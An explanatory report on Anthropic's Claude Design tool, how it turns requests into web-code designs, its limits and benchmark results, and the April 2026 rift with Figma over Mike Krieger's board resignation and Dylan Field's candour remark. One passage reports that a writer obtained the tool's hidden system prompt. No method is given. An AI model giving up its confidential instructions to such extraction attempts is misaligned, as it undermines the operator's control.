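# Claude Design and the rift between Anthropic and Figma

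## What were Anthropic and Figma to each other before April 2026?

Claude Design is a tool from the AI company Anthropic that turns written requests into visual work, including slides and prototypes (clickable mock-ups of an app or website, used to test an idea before building it). Anthropic released it on 17 April 2026, and many people saw it as a rival to Figma, a design-software company in San Francisco. Figma was also Anthropic's customer and had used its Claude models in Figma products for about a year. Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive, sat on Figma's board until he resigned on 14 April, according to a regulatory filing (Figma, 2026). Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, later publicly questioned Anthropic's candour, and some founders of other software companies began to fear that Anthropic would try to take their customers too.

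### Figma and the shared canvas

Field and Evan Wallace, who knew each other from Brown University, founded Figma in 2012. They chose a technology before they had a product. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Figma CEO Dylan Field About Design and AI*, Field recalled listing the technologies that were changing around 2011 and crossing them off until only drones and WebGL remained. WebGL lets a web page use the computer's graphics chip. Most developers then considered it a toy, but Wallace's experiments had convinced him and Field that a browser could run heavy graphics software that people expected to have to install.

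Designers who laid out app screens in those years often used Sketch, a desktop program, and ended up with folders of numbered versions of the same file. A Figma design has a web address, and anyone with the link opens the same current file. Several people can edit it at once on a canvas, a shared visual workspace where they place, move and edit the parts of a design.

When Field and Wallace asked potential users about working together in one file, nearly all said they did not want it. Field attributes this to the habits of design agencies, where designers worked alone and then showed the client a finished piece. One person commented under the launch announcement, "If this is the future of design, I'm changing careers." Field says many early users came for better drawing tools and simplicity, and that customers began asking loudly for more shared space during the pandemic.

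Running in the browser also made Figma easy for non-designers to get into, which probably mattered more than designers' tastes. Figma's *Form 10-K* (2025), the company's annual report to US regulators, puts non-designers at about two-thirds of monthly users in the last quarter of 2025. They include developers, product managers, marketers and writers. Viewing and commenting on a file are free, so designers introduce colleagues to the software whenever they send them a link. Figma then sells subscription seats to those who need to do more.

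Large customers also keep their design systems in Figma. A design system is a company's approved set of colours, fonts, spacing rules and reusable interface parts, such as buttons. When the company changes a button, it can change it everywhere. At GitHub, the code-hosting company, even a small update to the design system can touch more than 7,400 named style values and tens of thousands of lines of code, according to Figma's *Prepared Remarks* (2026), the text of its February earnings presentation. Moving a system that size to another tool would be a lot of work, although Figma warned shareholders that AI could make such moves easier by recreating design systems automatically.

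Adobe agreed in September 2022 to buy Figma for $20 billion, but the two companies dropped the deal in late 2023 because they saw no clear path to regulators' approval. Figma instead listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 31 July 2025, at $33 a share according to CMSWire. That price valued it at nearly $20 billion, and the shares more than tripled on the first day (Field and Altman, 2026, *Figma's Dylan Field on the Future of Design*). By 18 February 2026 the price had fallen from above $140 to about $23, during a wide sell-off of software companies that investors thought AI might displace (Gerut, 2026, *Figma investors cheer 40% growth, ties to Anthropic and OpenAI*). Figma's revenue still grew 41% in 2025, to $1.056 billion.

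### Anthropic's two lines of business

Anthropic earns money from its Claude models in two ways. One is as a model supplier, selling other companies access to the models. The customer's software sends requests to the model through an API, a paid connection between the two companies' systems. The supplier usually bills by the token, a small piece of text such as a word or part of one. Someone using a Figma product that runs on Claude doesn't need to deal with Anthropic, because Figma passes on the request, receives the model's answer and pays the bill.

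Figma's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from roughly 92% earlier in 2025 to 86% in the fourth quarter. Gerut attributes the decline to the expense of running AI at scale. That expense covers every model Figma used, so the decline can't be used to work out how much Figma paid Anthropic.

Anthropic's other line of business is selling its own products. It sells subscriptions to Claude, its AI assistant, to individuals and companies, and it makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and changes software on a user's instructions. *Anthropic just launched Claude Design* (2026), a news report from the day of the launch, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $30 billion by early April 2026. Those totals combine both lines of business. The report also described the company as moving from supplying models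 towards selling finished products.

Figma was a customer of Anthropic's API, but before April 2026 the two companies were already selling to some of the same people. A developer could describe an interface to Claude Code and get a working version without opening Figma, and Figma sold a tool that wrote software from a prompt.

### How the two companies came to be connected

That tool was Figma Make, which Figma announced in May 2025. A user describes an app or provides an existing Figma design, and Make produces a working prototype or a simple web app that the user can publish online. At launch it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to eWeek's *Go From Design-to-Prototype in Minutes With Figma's New AI Feature*. Figma also added Claude to Figma Sites, its website builder. There, a designer can select an element and describe an effect, such as a tilt when the mouse passes over it, and Claude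 writes the code.

Figma later brought newer Claude models into Make, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's customer case study *Figma transforms ideas into interactive software with Claude*, Figma product manager Alex Mullans said that the company regularly evaluated various models and that Claude consistently gave the right mix of speed, accuracy and understanding of what the user meant. An engineer on Make said earlier models had been intelligent but lacked taste. Praise is expected in marketing material, but the case study is still good evidence that Claude was central to Make. Make was also important to Figma, with weekly users growing by more than 70% in the last quarter of 2025 and over half of the customers spending above $100,000 a year building in it every week.

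Figma's files also connected to Anthropic's own products. In June 2025 Figma released a test version of its MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard that lets AI agents use other software, and Figma's server lets an agent read a design directly. Kenny explains in *Claude Code + Figma for non-technical designers* that a user gives the agent a link to part of a Figma file, and the agent reads the components, spacing and structure and writes web code from them. Claude Code was one of the first tools that Figma supported. In January 2026 the companies added a way to turn conversations with Claude into diagrams in FigJam, Figma's online whiteboard.

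Anthropic lists the Figma connection in its public directory of add-ons for Claude, which also includes Adobe and Canva, another design company. The entry, Anthropic's *Figma*, warns that Anthropic does not control outside developers' tools and cannot verify that they will work as intended, so Figma, which built the connection, is responsible for it.

### Code to Canvas, step by step

The last tie before the launch was also the most prominent. On 17 February 2026 Figma released a feature that brings interfaces from Claude Code into Figma as editable designs. Figma has called it "Claude Code to Figma", but the usual name is Code to Canvas. Field demonstrated it to investors the next day, and Codeminer42's *Figma Code to Canvas* (2026) gives a developer's account of the mechanism. Together they yield this sequence:

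1. The developer installs Figma's MCP server and connects a Figma account.
2. The developer has Claude Code build an interface and opens the result in a browser.
3. The developer types an instruction such as "Send this app to Figma." A script captures the page as the browser has drawn it and sends its structure to Figma.
4. Figma rebuilds the page as layers and returns a link. The result is more than a screenshot, since the text remains editable and each button is a separate object. The developer can send a whole screen, the app in one particular state, or a single element such as a card.
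5. Colleagues open the same canvas, change things by hand or by prompting an AI, and lay alternatives side by side.
6. Once they settle on a version, the developer goes back to Claude Code, which reads the design through the MCP server and turns it into code.

The sixth step, from canvas to code, had been possible since 2025. The move from code to canvas was new in February. Field told investors that many developers using AI now start in Claude Code, where they work alone and polish one idea at a time, screen by screen and prompt by prompt. Code to Canvas gave them a reason to come to Figma after the first version existed. Field was showing a prepared example, so the demonstration is better evidence of what Figma hoped people would do than of how well the feature worked on real projects.

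### What "partner" meant

Press coverage treated the release as a partnership. Gerut wrote that Figma had announced one with Claude Code, and Figma's annual report had listed the Figma app inside Claude under "partnerships and integrations". But when the journalist Alex Heath asked Field on 18 February whether the Claude Code integration reflected a formal commercial partnership with Anthropic, Field called it "pretty much purely organic" (Heath, 2026, *Figma's answer to the AI software sell-off*). "We talked with the engineers, and then we got marketing involved," he said, adding that Figma should do the same with many other companies.

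Figma did so almost at once. On 26 February it released a similar link with Codex, the coding agent of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) said the link expanded "the partnership between the two companies", which already included a Figma app in ChatGPT and OpenAI models on Figma's platform. On 6 March the feature reached GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, as GitHub's *Figma MCP server can now generate design layers from VS Code* (2026) announced. TechInformed, a trade publication, concluded that Figma was building a layer that many vendors could connect to, "not a partnership". That seems right for Code to Canvas, which Anthropic had nine days before OpenAI but not exclusively.

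Field's answer covered only the integration. Separately, Anthropic sells Claude models to Figma, which it presents as a customer of the Claude Platform, its service for companies that build on its models. In its case study, Anthropic does not give the price, volume or length of any agreement, or mention exclusivity or a promise to stay out of design software. Whether the two companies privately agreed to anything of that kind is unclear. The evidence supports calling Figma a "partner" in the sense of a paying customer whose engineers and marketers also worked with Anthropic's on joint features, but not in the sense that Anthropic had a duty to stay out of Figma's market.

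Figma also depended on Anthropic more than Anthropic depended on Figma. Figma told shareholders that it generally relied on outside models for its AI features and could not control their price or availability. It warned that a supplier might run short of capacity, put other customers first, change its terms for the worse or end the relationship. In the same report, it warned that customers might move to vendors whose tools go straight from a prompt to a finished product. Figma had other suppliers, including OpenAI, but its staff had said in Anthropic's case study that they thought Claude was the best fit for Make.

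On Figma's February earnings call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Field whether he was "letting the fox into the henhouse" by working so openly with Anthropic. Field replied that virtually every leading AI lab already used Figma to design the products that offered its models. If so, the labs also needed Figma for something, but they could still decide to compete with it.

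## How does Claude Design turn a request into a design?

Claude Design builds its designs as web pages, even when the result is a slide deck, a printed one-page summary or an animation. A user describes what they want in a conversation with Claude, Claude writes the code for a page, and the browser draws that page on a canvas beside the conversation. When the user asks for a change, Claude changes the code and the canvas shows the new version.

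### Why the output is code

The code is mainly HTML, which describes the parts of a page, such as headings, text boxes and buttons. Styling code sets the colours, fonts and spacing, and JavaScript, a programming language that browsers can run, controls what happens when someone clicks. A sign-up form built this way can accept an email address, and its button can open the next screen. An image generator could make a picture of the same form, but it would be only a grid of coloured dots that nobody could type into.

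Code also makes a design easier to change. It stores the words on a button as text and the button's colour as a value, so Claude or the user can change either one without changing anything else. A page can also contain nearly anything a browser can run. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Design to speed up graphic design projects* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic staff made an interactive three-dimensional globe with controls for changing its appearance.

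Claude Design has no image model, though, which makes it a poor fit for logos. Its originator acknowledges this and advises people to bring an existing logo (Parrott, 2026, *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it*). A logo often depends on one distinctive shape, and Claude has to write each curve in code as a string of coordinates, which is probably a hard way to draw something original. Syracuse University's IT department recommends the tool for content that someone already has, such as a list of contacts and deadlines for students (*Claude Just Got a Visual Side*). Before Claude Design, Claude could write such a list, but the person then had to lay it out.

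Claude Design seems to rely on a general model rather than one made for design. At launch it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released the day before. Linas Valiukas obtained the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and discussed it in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*. Under these instructions, Claude works in HTML and leaves out anything unnecessary: "One thousand no's for every yes." Valiukas also found 55 tools for the model to use and an agent that checks the work. He thinks rules like the one quoted produce most of the quality, because models trained on the web otherwise pad every section with bullet points, statistics and icons. He may be right, but confirming how much the rules contribute would require comparing designs made with and without them.

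### A designer's side project

In the autumn of 2025, Nate Parrott was working with two engineers as the only product designer on a version of Claude Code for VS Code, a popular code editor. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the engineers on Claude Code began finishing far more features, while Parrott was still designing at his old pace.

He first pasted Claude Code's text output into Claude with screenshots and asked it to design a new feature, but the results were poor. He kept experimenting as a side project for about a month, until he noticed how good Claude was at HTML. He then built a split view, with the conversation on the left and the page on the right, and condensed Anthropic's fonts, colours and brand principles into prompts so the output would look like Anthropic's own work.

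Parrott shared this with his team as a small internal prototype. Product designers immediately started using it to make clickable mock-ups. In older tools, they had to draw every state of every screen and link them by hand.

Anthropic Labs, the group that develops Anthropic's experimental products, assigned people to the project after a team offsite. At a pitch session there, everyone made slides with Parrott's tool, often during the meeting and just before their turn to present. The team stopped thinking of it as only a tool for product mock-ups. Parrott doesn't say when the offsite took place, so it's unclear from his account when Anthropic decided to turn the prototype into a product. The date matters to Figma's later complaint because Mike Krieger became co-lead of Labs in a reorganisation at the start of 2026, while he was still on Figma's board.

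### One sign-up flow, from brand to code

Suppose two founders are building an app for neighbours to lend each other tools. They need a sign-up flow with three screens: one for an email address and password, one for a postcode, and one showing the tools available nearby. They have some code, a logo and a slide deck they showed to investors.

They would start with the design system. Claude can extract one from a codebase, Figma files, slide decks, logos or fonts, as Anthropic explains in *Set up your design system in Claude Design*. The result typically covers colours, fonts, components and page layouts. One source is enough, although more give Claude more to work with. If the founders have built their buttons and forms in React, a common library for building interfaces from reusable parts, a command in Claude Code reads those parts directly. Anthropic advises them to test the design system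 on a sample page before publishing it to colleagues.

Anthropic warns in its *Claude Design admin guide for Team and Enterprise plans* that teams without a design system get "functional but generic output". Parrott similarly warns that, without direction, Claude falls back on a few styles that people would probably recognise.

To get a first draft, the founders describe the goal, layout, content and audience. Claude may ask questions before it begins. In *How far does Claude Design get you*, a test by the software consultancy Freeport Metrics, each question came with some ready-made answers, a space to type another, and a "you decide" button. The draft then appears on the canvas as three working screens. Parrott usually asks for about ten options, expects most of them to be bad, and has Claude combine the good parts of one or two. He also suggests starting with wireframes, plain outlines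 without finished colours or images, because Claude makes them much faster.

The founders now have several ways to refine the draft:

- They can use the chat for broad changes, such as asking for the postcode before the password.
- They can click on one element and leave a comment, for example to turn a row of options into a dropdown menu.
- They can drag, resize or retype things on the canvas themselves. These edits don't involve the model, so they use no tokens.
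- They can ask Claude for a slider, perhaps one that adjusts the space between the form's fields. Claude writes the slider as another piece of code, and moving it changes a number in the design.

A new design is private. To show it to a few neighbours or colleagues, the founders send a link and choose whether each person can view, comment or edit. A design is running code, so opening someone else's could be risky. Anthropic therefore displays it in a sandbox, a closed-off frame on a separate web domain, where its code can't reach the viewer's Claude account or login.

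The founders can also export the flow. An HTML file keeps the buttons working, while a PDF gives them flat pages to print or email. Other formats include PowerPoint and Google Slides, and Claude Design can send work directly to outside products, including Canva, Miro and several Adobe tools. Figma is not one of the listed products, although Claude accepts Figma files as material for a design system.

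The last step is the handoff to Claude Code. In *Claude Design just dropped*, Nervegna describes copying one command from Claude Design and pasting it into Claude Code, which fetched the design file and began building. At the handoff, the prototype of the tool-lending app only imitates a sign-up, so Claude Code has to add the code that stores accounts, checks passwords and looks up tools. Parrott likewise recommends Claude Design for early ideas and for getting colleagues to agree on a direction, and Claude Code for software that real customers will use.

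### What has changed since the launch

At launch, Claude built a design system from a team's files, and a finished design went to Claude Code as a bundle. An update in June 2026 connected Claude Design more closely to Claude Code (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic's design assistant now works better with its coding agent*). Teams could import their existing design systems, including from code on their own computers. Claude also began to check its output against the imported system and correct mistakes before the user saw the result.

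A developer could now send an interface from Claude Code to Claude Design, edit it on the canvas and send it back, much as Code to Canvas had allowed with Figma since February. Claude Code could continue from the existing work instead of reconstructing it from a screenshot.

The June update also added more layout controls to the canvas, so users can make some changes without using tokens. This matters because asking Claude in the chat to move a button uses the same allowance as the user's other conversations and Claude Code. Claude Design once had a separate weekly allowance, but Anthropic has since merged it with the general one.

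Claude Design also gained new connectors. In April, Canva was the only outside design product that Anthropic named as a destination. By December, Anthropic's *Claude Design*, the product's main page, also listed Adobe, Gamma, Lovable, Miro, Replit, Vercel and Wix. Lovable and Replit can turn a design into a finished app, so the tool-lending founders could send their sign-up flow to either one without opening Claude Code.

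In September Anthropic began folding Claude Design into Claude's main interface. Users had complained about having to choose the right tool for each task (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic To Fold Claude AI Features into One Interface, Launches Document Tools*). They can now ask for a design in any conversation, and Claude selects which of its abilities to use. Presentations have moved to a separate tool, Claude Slides. The original Claude Design site closes on 14 December 2026, and customers have until then to move their design systems across.

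Claude Design left beta on 8 October and became available on every Claude plan, including the free one, according to Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026). In April only paying subscribers could use it. Design systems, the feature Anthropic considers most important for good results, are still in beta and require a paid plan. Claude Design is off by default for organisations with zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not store their requests and answers, and for those with special settings for US health-privacy law.

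It's less clear which model Claude Design uses today. A competitor, Moda, checked Anthropic's product and help pages on 9 September for its review, *Claude Design* (2026), and found that they no longer named a model. Parrott recommended Claude Opus 5 in July because it was better than earlier Opus models at reading charts, diagrams and screenshots. Now that the tool works inside ordinary conversations, it presumably runs on whichever Claude model the conversation uses.

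Anthropic says more than one million people used Claude Design in its first week. In October, it also reported that people had made over 45 million documents, slide decks and designs since these tools became available in every conversation the month before. Both numbers indicate a lot of interest, but neither measures how many people regularly use Claude Design for design work. The first includes anyone who tried the tool once, and the second may consist largely of documents and slides.

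### Known limits

*Get started with Claude Design*, Anthropic's help page for new users, includes a list of problems. The most significant for a team is that simultaneous editing by two or more people, the ability Figma built its business on, "is still basic and may not work reliably".

Claude Design also has no version history, so if the founders want to keep their sign-up flow while trying a different one, they have to tell Claude to save the current one first. Comments sometimes disappear before Claude reads them, and Anthropic suggests pasting the text into the chat when that happens. Very large codebases can slow the browser down or cause errors, so Anthropic recommends linking them through Claude Code.

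An imported design system can be no better than its source. If a company's code contains four slightly different blue buttons, Claude cannot reliably tell which one the company wants. Design systems that customers move from the old site may also need cleaning up, which Claude offers to do. Companies that automatically delete old material can permanently lose a design system they moved across if nobody opens it for long enough, even if people keep opening designs that use it.

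### How good are the designs?

People who tried Claude Design itself have reported mixed results. Freeport Metrics tested it on a business system with many screens and got a consistent set of colours, font sizes, buttons, table rows and pop-up windows, followed by a working prototype. The consultancy didn't consider the result ready for production. It found that the realism of the output depended on how well people had explained what the system should do, as well as how it should look. Nervegna was impressed when the tool filled a prototype with real hotels, room rates and car parks that nobody had supplied, but found first outputs often noticeably rough. These are single trials without a comparison, so they're better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

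Claude models have been tested more systematically in other settings. *FigmaEval* (2026) is a benchmark of 84 open-ended tasks in which AI agents make editable interface designs inside Figma. The designs are scored on 22 criteria covering usability, visual quality and the quality of the design file. Professional designers also compared designs without knowing which model had made them. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, with about 87% on the criteria and an Elo rating of about 1,220. Elo is calculated from wins and losses in paired comparisons, so the rating shows that designers tended to prefer this model's work to that of its rivals, but not whether they would have used it. The agents also worked with Figma's tools rather than Claude Design's.

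*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to what Claude Design does. The researchers gave 24 tasks to Claude and four other tools that write interfaces in web code, and collected one interface per task from each. Eight tasks concerned the organisation of information, eight visual style and eight behaviour, such as a booking that a user must complete in several steps. The researchers used ordinary Claude with its default settings, without Claude Design's instructions, a company's design system or any rounds of correction.

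They first measured whether each tool built what it had announced. Two people scored every specific promise in the tool's explanation, giving 1 point if the interface fully met it, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it didn't. The tool's score is the average of these points. If Claude promised four features for the tool-lending sign-up, built two fully, built one partly and left one out, it would score 2.5 out of 4, or 0.63. Claude's actual average score was 0.87, the best of the five tools.

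The second measure was whether the interface met needs that the request implied but did not state. Each task contained two established design principles, and the same two people marked each as present or absent. Claude met 26 of 48. It did well on the organisation of information (13 of 16) and on style (12 of 16), but met only 1 of 16 on behaviour. The missing principles included showing users what is happening, letting them undo a step, and helping them recover from mistakes. Three of the other tools did no better on behaviour, while ChatGPT did best, with 6 of 16.

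The two results are consistent if Claude mostly builds what it plans but leaves things out of the plan. Claude Design's checking agent and longer instructions, or a newer model, might prevent some of these omissions. They would be hard for a beginner to notice, because a form with no error messages looks finished until somebody mistypes a password. The two founders would probably do well to ask specifically for the error message, the back button and the "email already registered" screen.

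## What happened between 14 and 20 April 2026?

Claude Design was partly expected when Anthropic released it on Friday 17 April. Earlier that week, the technology site The Information had reported that Anthropic was preparing Claude Opus 4.7 and a tool for designing websites and presentations. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Anthropic prepares Opus 4.7 and AI design tool*, said both could arrive within days and named Figma and Adobe among the companies the tool would compete with.

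On Tuesday 14 April, Mike Krieger told Figma that he was leaving its board immediately. Figma's general counsel signed the legal notice that day, and the company filed it on Wednesday. It's unclear whether Krieger decided before or after The Information's report, so the leak may have hurried him.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on Thursday and said it was much better than the previous model at graphic design and interpreting images. Claude Design followed on Friday. Claude could already produce designs, but Keegan took the dedicated app as a sign that design was now a major part of Anthropic's plans for business customers (*Anthropic launches "Claude Design," sending shares of Figma and Adobe down*).

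Figma lost a second director around the same time. On the day of the launch, Mamoon Hamid, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, told the board that he would not stand for re-election in June. Figma gave no reason. Hamid had already left two board committees in February, so he may well have been planning to leave before Claude Design was known outside Anthropic.

On Monday 20 April, Field spoke at a private event about AI. Andrew Reed, a Figma director and a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked him about his relationship with Anthropic. *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* (Konrad, 2026) reports that Field praised Krieger but questioned Anthropic's candour. Konrad confirmed the remarks with two people in the room, and they became public when the story appeared on 23 April.

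### Krieger's two jobs

Krieger co-founded Instagram and joined Anthropic in May 2024 as chief product officer, in charge of product engineering, product management and product design (Anthropic, 2024). He still held that post when he joined Figma's board on 21 July 2025, ten days before Figma's shares began trading. Figma must therefore have known that it was choosing a director who ran products at one of its suppliers.

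Many news reports about Krieger's resignation still called him Anthropic's chief product officer, but he had left that post three months earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* announced that he would join Labs to work alongside Ben Mann, while Ami Vora took over the product organisation. Hayden Field's *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* (2026) described Krieger and Mann as co-leads of Labs. Krieger's new title was "member of technical staff", and he reported to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

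Krieger's new job was lower in rank but closer to the product that caused the trouble, since Labs built Claude Design. It is unclear how much he worked on it, and Parrott had started the project before Krieger moved to Labs.

Figma's directors don't seem to have expected him to leave soon. In February 2026, a month after his move, he joined the committee that sets executives' pay, according to Figma's *Definitive Proxy Statement (DEF 14A)* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting. Figma reserves that committee for independent directors, so the board presumably thought his work for Anthropic didn't disqualify him.

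He resigned about two months later, after just under nine months on the board. He gave up 48,179 share units, which were worth about $1.5 million when Figma granted them and about $887,000 at the closing price on the day he left. He would have received the first third of the shares on 1 August.

### What "no disagreement" means

Figma's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) stated that Krieger's decision was "not due to any disagreement with Figma" about its operations, policies or practices. The wording comes from US securities rules. A listed company has four business days to report that a director has resigned. If the director left because of a disagreement on one of those subjects, and an executive knows it, the company must also describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. Many companies include a sentence like Figma's to show that this extra requirement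 doesn't apply.

The sentence is decent evidence that Krieger did not leave over how Figma was run, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements in such a notice. But it doesn't explain why he left. A director who resigns because his employer is about to launch a competing product may have no quarrel with the company. It also doesn't cover disputes between Figma and Anthropic, so Figma could truthfully file it on Wednesday and Field could still criticise Anthropic on Monday.

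### When a director's employer becomes a competitor

Figma is incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their company a duty of loyalty. They have to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own and those of any other employer. Directors can still have other jobs, and the duty doesn't automatically prevent them from working for a competitor, but it restricts how they can use what they learn as directors.

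*Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a leading Delaware case, shows how serving as a director of one company while working for another can go wrong. Two directors of the engineering company UOP also worked for Signal, its majority owner. They used UOP's information to work out how much Signal could afford to pay for the remaining shares, and didn't share the result with UOP's other directors. Delaware's Supreme Court held that they owed UOP undivided loyalty despite their jobs at Signal.

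Likewise, Krieger was not allowed to use Figma's unreleased plans to help Anthropic build a competing product. He presumably also had to keep Anthropic's plans confidential, which would have limited what he could tell Figma. Directors with such a conflict usually recuse themselves. They disclose that a conflict exists, don't receive the papers on the subject, and leave the room while the others discuss it and vote.

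Figma also reported paying three companies in which other directors' venture capital firms held large stakes, and stated that those directors had taken no part in discussions about the dealings. Its list of such dealings doesn't include Anthropic, although Figma was paying to use Claude. The list is limited to dealings above $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest, and Figma may have decided that Krieger's interest in Claude sales to one customer was too small to count. The omission therefore doesn't show whether he stayed out of discussions about Anthropic.

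Recusal becomes impractical when the conflict covers much of the company's business. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 after Google had moved into phone and computer operating systems. Steve Jobs said Schmidt would have had to miss ever larger parts of Apple's meetings. Krieger was probably heading for the same problem, because a Figma director could hardly discuss the company's AI strategy in 2026 without discussing competing AI design tools. Resigning was a normal solution, but it is harder to say whether he should have done it sooner.

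A separate rule, section 8 of the Clayton Act, is part of US antitrust law. It bans interlocking directorates, in which one person serves as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The government doesn't have to prove that the person did anything wrong or that anyone was harmed. The ban has several limits, though, and they make it a poor fit for Krieger's case:

- He was a director of Figma, so he would also have had to be a director or officer of Anthropic. Only officers chosen by the board of directors count. A chief product officer might qualify, but a "member of technical staff" probably would not.
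- Small overlaps are exempt. One exemption applies if either company's competing sales were below 2% of its total sales in its last full financial year. For Figma, 2% of 2025 revenue is about $21 million. Claude Design had no sales in 2025, so a case would have to rest on older products, such as Figma Make and Claude Code.
- If the companies became competitors only after the person took the seat, that person has a year to step down. If the launch of Claude Design was what made Anthropic a competitor, Krieger could have stayed until April 2027.

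Section 8 therefore doesn't explain why he left three days before the launch. The duty of loyalty explains it better, because that kind of conflict can begin as soon as a director knows what his employer is planning. Whether he handled it properly depends on when he learned that Anthropic would release a design product, when he told Figma, and which board papers and meetings he had access to in between. It also depends on whether any confidential Figma information reached the Claude Design team.

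In its filings, Figma neither answers those questions nor accuses Krieger of anything. The answers could matter legally because Figma's certificate of incorporation protects directors from paying damages for many kinds of mistake, but not for breaching the duty of loyalty.

### What Figma's shares did

The closing prices below come from Twelve Data's *Historical data* (2026). Each change is measured from the previous trading day's close.

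| Date | Event | Figma's closing price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 13 April | | $19.17 | +5.6% |
| Tue 14 April | Krieger resigns | $18.41 | −4.0% |
| Wed 15 April | Figma files the notice | $20.33 | +10.4% |
| Thu 16 April | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 | $20.32 | 0.0% |
| Fri 17 April | Anthropic launches Claude Design | $18.90 | −7.0% |
| Mon 20 April | Field speaks at the private event | $19.00 | +0.5% |

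On launch day Figma's share price fell by $1.42, or 7.0%, from $20.32 to $18.90. With about 527 million shares outstanding, that took roughly $750 million off the company's market value.

Published figures for the fall range from about 6% to 7.7%, probably in large part because reporters checked the price at different times. Reuters' *Figma slides after Anthropic unveils Claude Design* (2026) put it at 6.4% while the market was still open. At the day's lowest price, $18.61, the fall was 8.4%. Twelve Data's percentage column shows a fall of 10.1% because it compares the close with Friday's opening price of $21.02, which was higher than the previous day's close.

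Adobe's shares fell much less that day, by 1.5%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Figma and Adobe shares fall after Anthropic releases design tool* (2026). Investors may have considered Figma more exposed because its main business is designing apps and websites, while Adobe also sells photo, video and document software.

Wednesday's 10.4% rise is harder to interpret. It came on the day Figma filed the notice, but a director's departure isn't obviously good news, especially when his employer is reportedly about to become a competitor. Adobe's shares also rose by roughly 5% in two days, compared with 10% for Figma. They went from $235.66 at Tuesday's close (ChartExchange, 2026) to about $248 at Thursday's, a figure implied by the prices Reuters gave on Friday. So some of Figma's rise was probably part of a wider recovery in software shares, and there is little reason to attribute the rest to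 Krieger's resignation.

The evidence that Claude Design caused Friday's fall is stronger. Figma's shares had been up as much as 5.6% that day before they reversed, and Adobe's also went from a gain to a loss. The total effect on Figma could have been larger than 7%, since investors who believed The Information's report might have sold before the launch.

Still, Figma's shares were volatile that spring, rising or falling by more than 5% on seven of the 21 trading days from 7 April to 5 May. On 23 April they fell 9.7%, more than on launch day. Investors were already gloomy about design software. By launch day, Figma had lost about 49% of its value since the start of the year and Adobe about 30%.

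The one-day fall in Figma's shares reflected what investors expected the company to earn, and they had only a few hours to judge Claude Design. It can't show whether any customer left Figma, or whether the new tool was good enough to make them leave. The shares still ended the launch week 4% higher than the week before, and on 4 May they closed at $19.99, within 2% of their price before the launch.

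## What did Dylan Field say about Anthropic, and what was his complaint?

At the private event on 20 April, Field criticized Anthropic in a single sentence: "They were not consistently candid in their communications." In the same answer to Andrew Reed, he praised Krieger. "Mike is a great guy, and he was awesome on the board," he said, according to Konrad.

After Konrad's story in April, the Wall Street Journal repeated the remark in late July, citing people who had attended the event. Hindustan Times also ran the Journal's article, as *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026). The attendees cited by the Journal may include Konrad's two sources, so its report isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

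Field made the remark to a closed audience on the first working day after the launch. Claude Design had been out for only three days, so he can't have been reacting to months of competition from it. Many people first saw the remark three months later, in July, and could easily take it for a new statement. Journalists made his words public, though Enterprise DNA's *A Silicon Valley backlash against Anthropic is building* said that Field "went public".

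### The echo of Sam Altman's dismissal

Field's sentence closely matches a famous line from OpenAI's board. When the board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, it announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Field changed "his" to "their" and left off "with the board". People at an AI event would almost certainly have recognised the line, so the allusion was probably deliberate. Konrad called the words "loaded", but it's unclear why Field chose them.

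If Field was quoting, his exact wording is weaker evidence of what Anthropic did, because someone making an allusion takes the whole phrase instead of choosing each word to fit the event. For example, "consistently" seems to imply that Anthropic was candid some of the time, but Field may have used the word only because OpenAI's board had.

OpenAI's board gave no examples when it dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Her complaint, like Field's, was partly about who hears of a product launch and when.

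But the comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect. Altman worked for OpenAI's board, which needed accurate information from him to supervise him. As Anthropic's customer, Figma could reasonably expect Anthropic not to mislead it, but it had no right to know Anthropic's plans unless Anthropic had agreed to share them.

### Competition or candour?

Anthropic could have wronged Figma by competing with it, or by telling it too little beforehand. If Anthropic had explained in January exactly what it was building, Figma would still have had a new competitor in April, but Field could hardly have complained about candour. Anthropic could also have been evasive about a product that turned out to do Figma no harm.

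In that sentence, Field complained only about communication. He didn't object to Anthropic making design software or accuse it of lying, breaking a contract or using Figma's confidential plans. Competition from a model supplier can't have been a new idea to him after the analyst's "fox into the henhouse" question in February.

Later coverage tends to obscure what Field was complaining about. *Silicon Valley turns on Anthropic as safety rhetoric clashes with commercial ambition* describes Claude Design as a shot across Figma's bow and then immediately quotes Field, so a reader could easily conclude that he was objecting to the product itself. He may well have resented the product too, but he didn't say so, and it can only be inferred from Figma's position.

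Field's praise for Krieger suggests that his complaint was with others at Anthropic. He may have accepted that Krieger had to keep the company's plans secret and thought that someone else there should have warned Figma. Or he may just have been polite about a former director in front of a room of people who knew them both.

### How much notice did Figma get?

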